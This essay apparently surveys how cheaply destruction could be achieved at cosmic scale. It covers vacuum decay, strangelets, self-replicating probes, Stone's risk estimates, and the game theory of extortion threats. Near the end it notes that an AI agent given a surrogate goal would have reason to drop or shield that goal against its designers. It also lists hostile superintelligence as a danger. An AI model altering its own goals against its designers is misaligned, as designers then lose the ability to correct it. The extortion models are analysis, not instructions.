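Earth's survival is good evidence against a nearby civilization that destroys every living planet it sees, because Earth has shown signs of life for far more than a billion years. It is very little evidence against one that waits for signs of technology. Our radio signals have traveled only a little over a hundred light-years, and anyone in Andromeda who looks at Earth today sees it as it was about 2.5 million years ago, long before the first city. There is also a selection effect, because only people whose planets have survived can consider this evidence.

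Korhonen gives a different reason to worry less about attack. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the signal that provoked it. A young civilization could settle other worlds in that time, so an attacker who wants to leave no survivors has to allow for the possibility that its target has spread.

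Other people are a much closer danger. A LessWrong post on space colonization discusses whether someone on Earth could collapse a huge structure under construction in space by firing a projectile at it, for far less than the structure cost. The builder might later command far more energy than anyone on Earth, but until the structure works, it is large, fragile and within range of people on Earth.

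### Do the first settlers keep what they hold?

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to take at technological maturity, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. In the past, each advantage for defenders ended when someone invented a way around it, as when cannon made castle walls vulnerable. At technological maturity there would be no more inventions. Later trades and gifts would still reflect who started with what, so MacAskill considers this one way that events this century could shape the very distant future.

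The way people divide up the stars would therefore matter a great deal. If stars belonged to whoever claimed them first, they would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would give them to whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress, because launching the ships takes so little energy. He estimates that reaching every star system in the Milky Way, and other galaxies as well, would take minutes or hours of the sun's output. This is plausible for small craft. Sending one tonne at 0.9 of light speed to each of 100 billion stars would take about eight hours of the sun's output, not counting losses or fuel for braking.

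He is right to state the argument conditionally. Wiblin goes further and says that whoever settles a galaxy first likely keeps it. Millidge's reasoning supports that fairly well for whole galaxies, but MacAskill's example is star systems, which can be only a few light-years apart. At that range, a beam can cover a moving habitat's possible positions without using much energy, and a star can't move out of the way. An owner might still be safe from conquest, because invaders have to slow down and then fight far from home. But it is harder to be safe from destruction, and an owner doesn't hold a star very securely if rivals can destroy everything around it.

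Some of the first settlers' advantage doesn't depend on war. *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, points out that a country or company that was first to claim the solar system's unowned resources could gain about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. It could then outgrow its rivals, turning a brief technological lead into a permanent one. By the time they reached space, it would be so much richer that even a large natural advantage for defense might not protect them.

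## Destruction that spreads by itself

The beams and projectiles in the last section cost more to use against a bigger or more scattered target. Self-spreading destruction, once started, grows without further spending by whoever started it. In a forest fire, for example, someone drops one match and the trees supply the rest of the energy, so the match costs the same whether ten trees burn or ten million.

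Destruction that spreads by itself matters more than any other kind to whether destruction is cheap, because it can overcome the protection that copies and distance provide. In the earlier example, destroying twenty copies of an archive cost $40,000 because the attacker had to pay $2,000 for each one. If a fire spread from copy to copy, the attacker would pay only the first $2,000. Scattering the copies would then help only if it left gaps the fire couldn't cross.

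Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that some kinds of destruction could spread between stars. His main candidates include vacuum decay, strange matter and self-replicating machines. He concludes that a civilization spread across a galaxy would almost certainly destroy itself this way eventually.

### A bubble in the vacuum

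In physics, the vacuum is the state of the fields that fill space when no particles are present. A vacuum is metastable if small disturbances die away but a state with less energy exists beyond an energy barrier. Space could stay in the higher-energy state for a very long time before falling into the lower one, just as diamond can last a very long time before turning into graphite.

The fall would start in one place. The essay *Destroying the universe* compares it to opening a fizzy drink, where the gas forms bubbles but each bubble needs energy to make its surface. A bubble of the lower vacuum with radius R has an energy of roughly

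E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of surface and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. If the radius is less than 2σ/ε, growing costs more than it releases, so the bubble shrinks away. Above that radius, growing releases energy and the bubble never stops.

The wall of a vacuum decay bubble would soon move at almost the speed of light, so nobody would get a useful warning. Matter as we know it couldn't exist inside. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out that other disasters leave rocks and gas, which might eventually form new stars and planets. Vacuum decay would leave nothing to rebuild with. If somebody could start a bubble, no other form of destruction would take as little effort relative to what it destroyed.

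### Weighing the top quark

The evidence for a metastable vacuum comes from the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. In this theory, the Higgs field gives other particles their mass. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated how much energy this field would have at strengths far beyond any experiment. With the best current measurements, that energy drops below the energy of our vacuum at a field strength of about 5 × 10^11 GeV. A GeV is a unit of energy or mass, roughly equal to the mass of a proton. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reach about 14,000 GeV.

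The result depends mostly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The vacuum would be stable if that mass were below 171.1 GeV. One standard average is 172.4 GeV, give or take 0.7, which is 1.9 standard deviations away from that limit. Another average, which relies on computer simulations of collisions and has a smaller stated error, is 5.1 standard deviations away, and a third is only 0.7 standard deviations away. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) gives a limit of about 171.5 GeV, which leaves some current measurements only about one standard deviation from stability.

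The Higgs boson's mass matters less. A stable vacuum would require a mass above 127.8 GeV, and CMS's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* reports 125.065 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV.

Better measurements could settle whether the Standard Model predicts a stable vacuum. Hiller and colleagues estimate that physicists need to know the top quark's mass to within 0.2 or 0.3 GeV and measure the strong nuclear force more precisely. Baer and Barger expect that an electron-positron collider could measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV. But nobody has tested the Standard Model at energies near 10^11 GeV, and Hiller and colleagues show that one undiscovered particle could be enough to make the vacuum stable.

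For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. Twenty replied, with an average answer of 45.6 percent. Seven gave 70 percent or more, because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 percent or less, and many of them expected unknown physics to change that prediction. The other six said 50 percent, often meaning that nobody can know yet.

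Even if the vacuum is metastable, natural decay is expected to take far longer than the age of the universe, so the danger to a civilization would come mainly from someone starting the decay.

### Starting one on purpose

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that the lowest-energy bubble of decayed vacuum able to grow contains only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50 kg person one meter. But the bubble has to contain at least about a thousand Higgs bosons, each with roughly 100,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC, all overlapping in a region billions of times narrower than a proton.

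Two colliding particles would almost never produce this, however fast they were moving. The chance per collision is something like e^−1000, or one in 10^434. Colliding many particles without arranging them carefully doesn't work either, because it makes a fireball, whose heat raises the energy barrier.

In a 2026 update, Strumia simulated a steady stream of electrons converging on one point from several directions. With favorable settings and many simplifications, a strong enough stream started vacuum decay, while one 10 percent weaker didn't. The electrons carried about 1.5 × 10^8 joules in total, about the energy in five liters of gasoline. Strumia says only a full calculation could show whether this would work.

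The machine would cost far more than the energy. *Destroying the universe* describes a straight accelerator 25 times as long as the distance to the moon that could accelerate particles to about 10^9 GeV. With the same technology, Strumia's electrons would need an accelerator about 50 times as long, or more than three times the distance from Earth to the sun. A civilization that could take stars apart might be able to build it.

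Tiny black holes might also start the decay, though physicists disagree about whether they would make it more likely. Creating one would take collisions at around 10^19 GeV. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical collider that could reach such energies and would be as large as the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at around 25 percent. More than half of that comes from a guess about quantum gravity, which nobody understands well. The survey asked physicists the same question on the assumption that our vacuum is metastable, and 11 of the 20 said zero. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, but their own breakdown implies at least 25 percent, because five people answered 90 percent or more, one said 50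 and one said 10. Multiplying either figure by the 45.6 percent chance of a metastable vacuum gives roughly 10 percent.

### The experiment that cosmic rays have run

*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces the worry that an experiment might start vacuum decay to a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. The usual answer is that cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years. If the most energetic one on record hit a proton in the air, the collision was about 50 times as energetic as those at the LHC. Earth has survived many such collisions, so today's colliders and the next few generations of them are almost certainly safe.

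Collisions between two cosmic rays can be far more energetic. Hut and Rees estimated that some have reached about 10^11 GeV. Strumia thinks such collisions have happened much more often than Hut and Rees's estimate implies, because cosmic rays are more concentrated near the stars or black holes that accelerate them.

But only a few particles take part in each of these collisions. Strumia finds that a thousand cosmic rays have never met at one point with enough energy. Even on the most generous assumptions, there have been fewer than about 10^70 collisions energetic enough to matter, far too few to expect an event with odds of one in 10^434. So natural collisions would not have started vacuum decay even if a skilled engineer could. This weakens the argument, made by four physicists in the survey, that if anyone could induce vacuum decay, it would already have happened.

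The selection effect from the last section also applies here, since a bubble would have left no observers. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using Earth's age. If natural catastrophes of this kind were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years, though this limit doesn't cover catastrophes that are triggered deliberately.

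### Strange matter

Ordinary atomic nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and a large enough lump of it might be more stable than any ordinary nucleus. If so, a small piece, called a strangelet, could convert the matter it touched into more strange matter. Stone suggests that colliding neutron stars might release strangelets, or an advanced civilization might make them. He writes that a strangelet hitting Earth would convert the whole planet.

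Whether a strangelet would keep growing depends on its electric charge. Nuclei have a positive charge, so a positive strangelet would repel them and stop growing, while a negative one would pull them in. Most calculations suggest that strangelets would be positive, which would make them harmless on Earth.

If negative strangelets can exist and last, destroying a planet would take very little effort. If the conversion released 1 MeV for each proton or neutron, converting Earth would release about 6 × 10^38 joules, three million times the energy needed to break it apart. The explosion could throw strangelets toward other worlds, but they would have to cross space and hit something. Because strangelets are charged, defenders could deflect them with magnetic fields. Stone himself thinks a very advanced civilization could probably solve the problem, perhaps by repelling strangelets with gravitational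 waves.

Cosmic rays provide some evidence here too, since heavy nuclei have been hitting the moon for billions of years without converting it. The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made that way would be moving fast and might break up before it could grow, while a collider with two opposing beams could make slower ones.

Neutron stars may offer a better test. Neutrons have no charge to repel a strangelet, so even a positively charged one would convert a neutron star. If strangelets were stable and common in space, every neutron star should have turned into strange matter by now. Proof that even one hadn't would be strong evidence against strangelets being both stable and common. Detecting a stable strangelet would show that the danger was possible, and measuring its charge would show whether it could threaten planets.

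### Machines that copy themselves

Self-replicating machines don't need any unknown physics, since bacteria already copy themselves. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. Stone worries about probes that carry weapons and hunt for civilizations.

If a one-tonne machine copied itself so that the total mass of machines doubled every year, they would equal the mass of Earth after about 73 years. Whoever released the first machine would have had to supply only one tonne. The growth can't stay that fast for long, because the machines use up the material nearby and must then travel to find more. Crossing the Milky Way would take them at least 100,000 years.

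Defenders can fight the machines, unlike a vacuum bubble. The researcher Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Stone's essay, argued that an advanced civilization could watch for dangerous replicators and destroy them before they became too numerous. Early detection would be critical. Suppose defenders keep a million tonnes of patrol craft in a star system. Ten years after the machines are released, the patrol craft outweigh them by about a thousand to one. After twenty years the two sides weigh about the same, and after thirty the machines outweigh the patrol craft by a thousand to one.

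Defenders can also copy their own machines, so self-replication doesn't automatically favor the attacker. Stone considers a probe that studies its victims' defenses and redesigns itself to beat them, but defenders could redesign their patrols too. The hardest place to defend is probably an empty star system, where machines could multiply for centuries before anybody saw them.

Whether self-copying machines could destroy things using few resources is not something a measurement in physics would settle, because it depends on how quickly the machines can copy themselves from raw rock, how early defenders can detect them, and how many systems nobody is watching.

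### Stone's ten dangers

Stone guessed how likely each danger is to be physically possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilization if somebody started it. The last column is the product of his two guesses.

| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
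| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The rows overlap, because a hostile superintelligence or alien civilization would presumably attack with something else on the list. Also, societal collapse may stay in one place. If we count only the first six rows and treat them as independent, Stone's guesses give a 71 percent chance that at least one danger is real and fatal.

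That total depends heavily on the guesses. Finnveden pointed out that the 50 percent for vacuum decay is the chance that it's possible in principle, and that the survey gave a much lower chance that technology could induce it. Using 10 percent for vacuum decay lowers the total to 48 percent. Stone says his conservative estimate for the other speculative physics would be about 1 percent, which lowers the total to 14 percent.

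Stone argues that a civilization couldn't defend itself against these dangers because, at the limits of technology, "offence will always win". His evidence is that countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. This compares destroying with building, so it doesn't show that defense must fail. For example, distance and unpredictable movement can make aimed weapons take a lot of resources to use. But Stone's conclusion doesn't depend on attackers winning every kind of fight, because a single weapon with no defense would be enough, and a vacuum bubble would be one.

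### A billion small chances

Stone then argues that somebody will eventually use it, whether by accident or on purpose. He thinks the likeliest motive is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. If each independent actor has a chance p of starting the destruction in any century, the chance that at least one of N actors starts it within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Suppose p is one in a billion. A million star systems accumulate a billion actor-centuries in 1,000 centuries, and the chance of disaster is then

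1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

After ten times as long, it is 99.995 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord, also commenting on the essay, pointed out that 100 billion settled systems would accumulate 100 billion actor-centuries every century. Keeping the total risk at 1 percent per century would require each system's risk to be about one in ten trillion.

Ord gave a simple model of how this changes the value of backups. Suppose each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilization ends only if all the planets fail in the same century. With n planets, the risk per century is about

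0.1ⁿ + n / 1,000,000

as long as n is fairly small. One planet has a 10 percent risk and two have about 1 percent. The risk is lowest at six planets, about seven in a million, and then rises, because each new planet adds more danger than protection. With a million planets it is 63 percent. In the earlier formula for common-cause failure, extra copies couldn't remove the shared risk, but here they increase it.

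### Why the chances may not add up

The formula applies only if someone can start the destruction. If there is a 10 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered, the chance of dying from it can't be more than 10 percent, even with a trillion actors. Physics may allow a state that nobody can create, although some physicists in the survey argued that arbitrarily advanced technology could do anything that physics allows. One reader of Stone's essay replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kg, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg.

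The risk can also fall over time. If the whole civilization has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a disaster in the first century, and that chance falls by 1 percent of its value every century, the chances over all future centuries add up to only 10 percent. Ord notes that achieving such a decline might take a deliberate and permanent effort.

The actors also do not have to be independent. If every settlement runs the same well-tested control system, a million settlements may be hardly more dangerous than one. But any flaw in that system would be in every settlement.

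Settlers can take laws and monitoring with them. Finnveden suggested sending AI monitors to prevent dangerous projects, and thinks people would probably have time to develop the monitors before interstellar settlement. An accelerator longer than the distance from Earth to the sun would be hard to hide from an inspector in the same star system. The inspector would need the power to act at once, because instructions from another star would take years to arrive. Ord suggested that settlers could share a constitution, or that most settlements could lack the means to cause a galactic disaster.

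The expansion of the universe limits how far a disaster can spread. A vacuum bubble that starts today can never reach galaxies now more than roughly 16 billion light-years away. In 100 to 150 billion years, expansion will have isolated the Milky Way and its nearest neighbors from everything else, though that wouldn't protect them from a bubble that started among them.

*Destroying the universe* models a civilization that settles galaxies at the speed of light, with settlers in some galaxies triggering vacuum decay as soon as they arrive. Galaxies near the edge survive because the bubbles of vacuum decay behind them never catch up. If there are 1,000 triggers on average in the region that settlers could reach, about 1.2 percent of the galaxies survive. If settlers instead take a million years after arriving to trigger decay, they can travel slightly slower than light and stay ahead. But if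 they average less than 99.99 percent of the speed of light, the bubbles overtake the edge and almost nothing survives.

### Rules for a galaxy

Stone has since become less certain. In his sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he gives a 20 to 70 percent chance, "depending on the day", that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization. He also now expects physics to favor defense in wars between spacefaring civilizations, though he still sees no defense against vacuum decay except perhaps fleeing at near light speed.

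Stone argues that disaster becomes inevitable only if actors are powerful, numerous and free to develop different goals, so reducing their power, number or freedom would reduce the danger. For example, a central enforcer could limit how many resources each civilization owns. He warns that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself, and that its surveillance would conflict with freedom.

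A limit on energy might also miss vacuum decay, the worst danger. Stone assumes that starting it would take at least a star's worth of energy, but Strumia's electron beams would need only as much energy as a few liters of gasoline contain. Inspectors would do better to look for enormous accelerators, unless somebody found a way to build small ones.

People could also keep the number of powerful actors low. Machines could harvest energy from other stars without any independent civilizations living there, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect the outside. Stone accepts that staying in the solar system would be safer still, but thinks it would give up too much of what the future could offer.

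Stone finds the most reassurance in the possibility that advanced civilizations will come to agree about morality. They would only have to agree not to do anything that risks destroying everyone. But if one civilization in a million rejected even that rule, about a thousand would reject it in a galaxy with a billion civilizations. Aliens might never have agreed to any such rules, and Stone thinks their existence would strengthen the case for expanding quickly, so that humanity could influence what they do.

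## How much leverage cheap destruction gives a threatener

Anyone who could start a vacuum bubble could also demand payment for not starting one. So when destruction takes few resources, threats can do harm even if nobody destroys anything, because victims may give up a great deal to prevent it. How much they give up depends on more than the resources an attack would take.

### Hurting as a way to bargain

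Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making its owner hand it over. An army must beat a city's defenders to take it, but a kidnapper can get a ransom without overpowering the parents, because they want their child back. Schelling called the ability to coerce people this way the power to hurt, and he saw its use as a vicious kind of bargaining. In the preface that Isegoria reprints, he described it as "not easy to use but used often", and his examples include strikes, boycotts and lawsuits as well as blackmail.

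For a threat to work, the victim has to believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to give in. The threatener also has to know what the victim values, and the victim has to know what the threatener wants.

Schelling added that a bargain is possible only if the victim would lose less by giving in than by suffering the harm. The threatener must also want the victim's compliance more than the victim's pain, because someone who mainly enjoys hurting the victim will simply do it.

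A threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling pointed out that violence still made the Danes submit. Adding up the damage attackers do therefore understates what they gain from being able to do it.

### Alice's button

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him in exchange for not pressing it.

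Cheap destruction is not enough to give someone leverage. Alice can destroy twenty times what she spends, but if Bob refuses, pressing the button will cost her $500 and bring her nothing. If she cares only about the money and nobody else is watching, she won't press it, so Bob can ignore her. This would be true even if pressing the button cost only $1.

Alice needs a reason to press the button after Bob refuses. Suppose pressing it would frighten other people into paying her $800. She would then press it if doing so cost her $500, but not if it cost $900. So a lower cost can make a threat easier to believe, but only if the threatener has something to gain by carrying it out.

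She could also commit herself in advance, for example with a machine that presses the button unless Bob pays. The cost of making a threat believable is separate from the cost of the attack. A machine that Bob can inspect might cost Alice far more than $500, but if she already has a reputation for ruthlessness, she might not need to spend anything extra.

Cheap destruction isn't necessary for leverage either. If Bob pays, Alice never spends the $500. If she has bound herself to press the button whenever he refuses, her threat is profitable on average as long as people like Bob pay more than a third of the time. If pressing the button cost her $9,000, the threat would still be profitable if they paid more than 90 percent of the time. Strikes cost workers their wages, and the American nuclear arsenal cost trillions of dollars, yet both can be effective threats.

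Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons can do little to defenseless people that an ice pick can't. He thought that by August 1945 the United States could have exterminated the Japanese without nuclear weapons, though slowly, through bombing, blockade, invasion and disease. Nuclear weapons made such destruction faster and let a country devastate an enemy without first defeating its army. In earlier wars between roughly equal powers, each side's army had largely shielded the people behind it. Much of the leverage that nuclear weapons give therefore comes from getting past defenses rather than from a low cost per death.

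### What a victim would pay

Suppose a victim holds 100 and an attack would destroy 50. The victim thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an attack if it refuses the demand, and no chance if it pays. It would lose an average of 25 by refusing, so if it weighs only this loss, it would pay up to 25. If it expected a 20 percent chance of an attack even after paying, it would pay no more than 15.

Now suppose that spending 3 on a defense would cut the damage from 50 to 2, and that the victim has time to build it before the attack. If the victim refuses to pay and builds the defense, it loses the 3 plus half of 2, or 4 on average, so it won't pay more than 4. If it has already built the defense, the 3 is spent either way, so it won't pay more than 1.

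In general, let L be the damage without a defense, c the cost of the defense, d the damage that would get through it, and p the chance of an attack after a refusal. If paying reliably prevents the attack, the most the victim will pay is whichever is smaller:

pL or c + pd

Once the defense exists, the victim will pay at most pd. The cost of the attack doesn't appear in either expression, so it matters only if it changes how likely an attack is or whether anyone makes the threat. Even if the victim is certain that refusing will bring an attack, it won't pay more than c + d, which is 5 in this example instead of 50.

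Building the defense early also means that most of the victim's money goes to defense instead of to the threatener. A victim that waits may pay the threatener 4, while one that has already spent 3 on defense will pay at most 1. If making the threat costs the threatener 2, it will lose money by threatening the defended victim.

Many defenses take too long to build once a demand has arrived. A victim that waited could then lose 25, so building early is worthwhile if the chance of facing a demand is more than one in eight. The cap also depends on the defense being affordable. If the defense in the example cost 40, refusing and building it would cost 41 on average, so the victim would do better to pay the full 25.

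### Demands that keep coming

The model assumes one demand from one threatener and a victim who considers nothing else. In practice, paying may bring the same threatener back or attract others. If paying would lead to later demands costing 15 in total, the victim should pay at most 10 now. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the risk of further demands is why many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in.

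Repeated demands make defense a better investment. Suppose the demand comes every year for ten years, and the victim replaces what it lost between demands. Without a defense, it would pay up to 25 each time, or up to 250 in total. With a defense that lasts all ten years and needs no upkeep, it would lose at most 13.

More threateners don't necessarily extract more. Suppose two people could each destroy the same property, worth 50, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of attacking if refused. If the victim pays neither, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one attacks, for an average loss of 37.5, so the two can't get more than 37.5 between them. Paying only one saves the victim an average of 12.5, because the other may attack anyway. With ten threateners, paying one and refusing the other nine saves only about 0.05.

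The essay on extortion calls this a threat auction and tentatively concludes that it works badly for the threateners, because a victim facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all. But a victim that refuses all ten will almost certainly suffer an attack. As destruction gets cheaper and more people can threaten it, threateners may collect less ransom and do more damage.

### Threats against moral trade

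Groups with different values can sometimes all get most of what they want. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other galaxy within reach, both groups might consider the result nearly ideal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that threats could undo the gains from trade. In their example, Bob cares a lot about whether animals are suffering and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Bob must either give up the resources or let the animals suffer. He will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whereas a voluntary trade would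 have left them both better off.

Some threats would probably fail, and even a small number of failures could be very costly. Suppose people spend a share s of all resources on carrying out threats, in the worst way they can find, and get as much good as possible from the rest. If a unit of resources can do w times as much harm as good, the value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is

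(1 − s) − ws

If s is 1 percent and harms count the same as benefits, the future keeps 98 percent of its value. If harms count 100 times as much, its value falls slightly below zero. MacAskill weights bad things such as suffering roughly four to ten times as heavily as good things such as happiness, which would leave 95 to 89 percent.

But those figures assume that people use the other 99 percent of resources perfectly. If they got only a tenth of the possible good from them, and harms counted ten times as much as goods, the harm would slightly outweigh the good. A tenth is not especially pessimistic, since MacAskill guesses in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

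The danger is even greater on moral views that put a limit on how good the future can be but not on how bad, and that hold that no amount of good makes up for the bad. On these views, carrying out enough threats could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. Threats can also do damage when every victim gives in. People with the best values may be the least willing to threaten anyone, so they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people.

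The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that they have "not particularly dug into this issue", and that little public research exists, partly because spreading knowledge about threats could encourage people to make them. They still think society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot. That seems reasonable, because the result depends heavily on unsettled moral questions.

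### Threats on the threatener's own land

The cap of c + pd on leverage applies only if the victim can defend whatever the threatener plans to harm. Bob can't defend the animals if Alice keeps them on her own land. Even if he protected everything he owns perfectly, she could still do what she threatened, so the only remaining cap is pL.

L can also be larger than everything Bob owns. Suppose he would rather lose 300 than see the animals suffer, and thinks Alice is 50 percent likely to carry out the threat. Avoiding the risk is then worth 150 to him, so if he has only 100, she can take all of it.

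Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy things than about threats to cause a specific harm, which they think generally give Alice more leverage for the same cost. They don't argue for this at length. Alice would have to feed and house the animals she threatens to harm, while burning Bob's library takes only a match. But Bob can protect his library, so Alice may get more leverage from a harm he can't prevent, even if it costs her more.

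Strong defenses could even make the problem worse. If distance keeps Alice from attacking Bob's star system, it also keeps Bob from sending anyone to hers to free the animals.

The method is old. According to Schelling, Caesar preferred to hold several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul he didn't trust, so that he could hurt those tribes without sending an army into the countryside. Once he had the hostages, village walls couldn't protect them. The tribes could try to stop him from taking hostages, but Alice doesn't need to take any, because she can breed her own animals. Schelling's preface also mentions people who hurt themselves to put guilt or shame on others. A hunger strike, for example, can put pressure on a government however well it guards its buildings.

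Laws against cruelty can stop what Bob's own defenses can't, if somebody can enforce them on Alice's land. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any legal system could reliably prevent all threats of this kind and still be acceptable to everyone. Existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail, but people may lawfully ask for money by saying they will be sad without it. A law against anything that somebody else hates would forbid almost everything.

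Threats can also be hard to tell from offers. If Alice was going to open a factory farm anyway because people buy the meat, Bob can pay her not to, and both gain. If she plans the farm only so that he will pay her to stop, she is extorting him. The two cases look the same from outside, and if Bob is known for paying, people who never wanted to farm may plan farms to get his money.

Bob is safer if powerful people share his values, because Alice then risks retaliation from all of them. Someone with unusual values has fewer allies. Bob also has less reason to give in if he can't check whether Alice keeps her word, and checking could be very difficult between distant stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine the bargaining happening before people have settled much of space, when checking would be easier.

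### Threats that would kill everyone

Defense also fails against a weapon that nobody can survive, such as vacuum decay, but anyone who uses one loses everything too. Suppose two sides hold 100 each, and one demands 20 from the other and threatens to destroy both if refused. If the threatener would carry out the threat, making it is worthwhile only if the victim is more than 83 percent likely to pay. The victim has good reason to suspect a bluff. If it thinks the chance of an attack after a refusal is 1 percent, it should pay no more than 1.

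That calculation includes only what the victim owns. A civilization might value its future far more than its present wealth. If it valued its future at a million, avoiding even a one in ten thousand chance of losing it would be worth giving up all 100 of its present wealth.

A threatener with little to lose is also more dangerous. If it has only 1 to lose, demanding 20 is worthwhile as long as the victim is more than about 5 percent likely to give in. Cheap doomsday weapons would therefore give the most new leverage to small groups, people who are dying, and governments about to lose a war.

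Someone who wants everyone dead, for example to end all suffering, has no use for a ransom and would probably act without making demands. The people best able to gain from a doomsday threat are those who care little about surviving but still want something the victim can give them.

Paying a threatener may achieve very little, because the threatener will still have the weapon afterward and other people may have it too. Unless the threatener gives up the weapon in a way that the victim can check, payment only delays the threat.

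Doomsday threats can also protect people. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Schelling noted that killing a hundred million people afterward would do nothing to stop the attack. But the Soviet Union could comply by not attacking, which meant giving up much less than if the threat had demanded territory.

### Refusing to pay

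A victim can try to discourage threats by never paying. Suppose one victim gets a demand every year and always pays 20. Another always refuses, and half of the threats against it end in an attack that destroys things worth 50, so it loses 25 per threat on average. The second victim loses less than the first if its reputation keeps threateners away in more than one year out of five. Until it has that reputation, it loses more by refusing than it would by paying.

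The United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that announcing a policy like this makes it more believable, because the government would lose credibility if it later gave in.

Threateners can make commitments too. Suppose each side can predict the other perfectly. A victim could prevent the threat by committing never to pay, since the threatener would foresee the refusal. But the threatener could instead commit to attacking after any refusal, and a victim who foresaw this would pay. According to the essay, it isn't obvious which of them would win. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the attack happens and neither side gains.

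A victim can also threaten to retaliate. Suppose Bob has a button that would cost Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in all. Her demand for $1,000 is then profitable only if people like him pay more than 71 percent of the time, up from 33 percent without retaliation. Bob's threat has the same weakness as hers, because pressing the button wouldn't get his money back. But people may find a promise of revenge easier to believe.

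Possible victims could agree to punish anyone who threatens one of them. Most people stand to gain from this if they don't expect to be threateners, but each would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Possible victims could also keep more of their wealth in forms that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge instead of money.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

Another approach accepts that some threats will fail and tries to make it harmless when the threatener carries them out. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an AI system that acts for somebody an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If the system takes a threat to make the sphere as seriously as a death threat, a threatener might as well threaten to make the sphere. If the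 system then refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the result is a platinum sphere instead of a death.

A surrogate goal doesn't reduce the threatener's leverage. In the earlier model, the system would still pay up to 25, because it cares about the sphere as much as its owner cares about the 50. But if the system refused, its owner would lose nothing. This would work even where defense is impossible. For example, Bob's system could care about Alice burning her own money as much as Bob cares about her mistreating animals.

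For the same reason, threateners have little cause to object to surrogate goals. They lose nothing if the victim gives them a different target that works equally well. By contrast, Baumann worries that they might punish a victim for adopting a policy of never giving in to threats, and that they would do so by harming something the victim really values.

Finding a suitable surrogate goal is difficult. The threatener has to believe that the system really cares about the platinum sphere, and making the sphere has to stay about as easy as carrying out the original threat. If platinum became scarce, death threats might be easier again. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. The system would also have a reason to drop the new goal or protect it with another surrogate, so its designers would have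 to prevent further changes.

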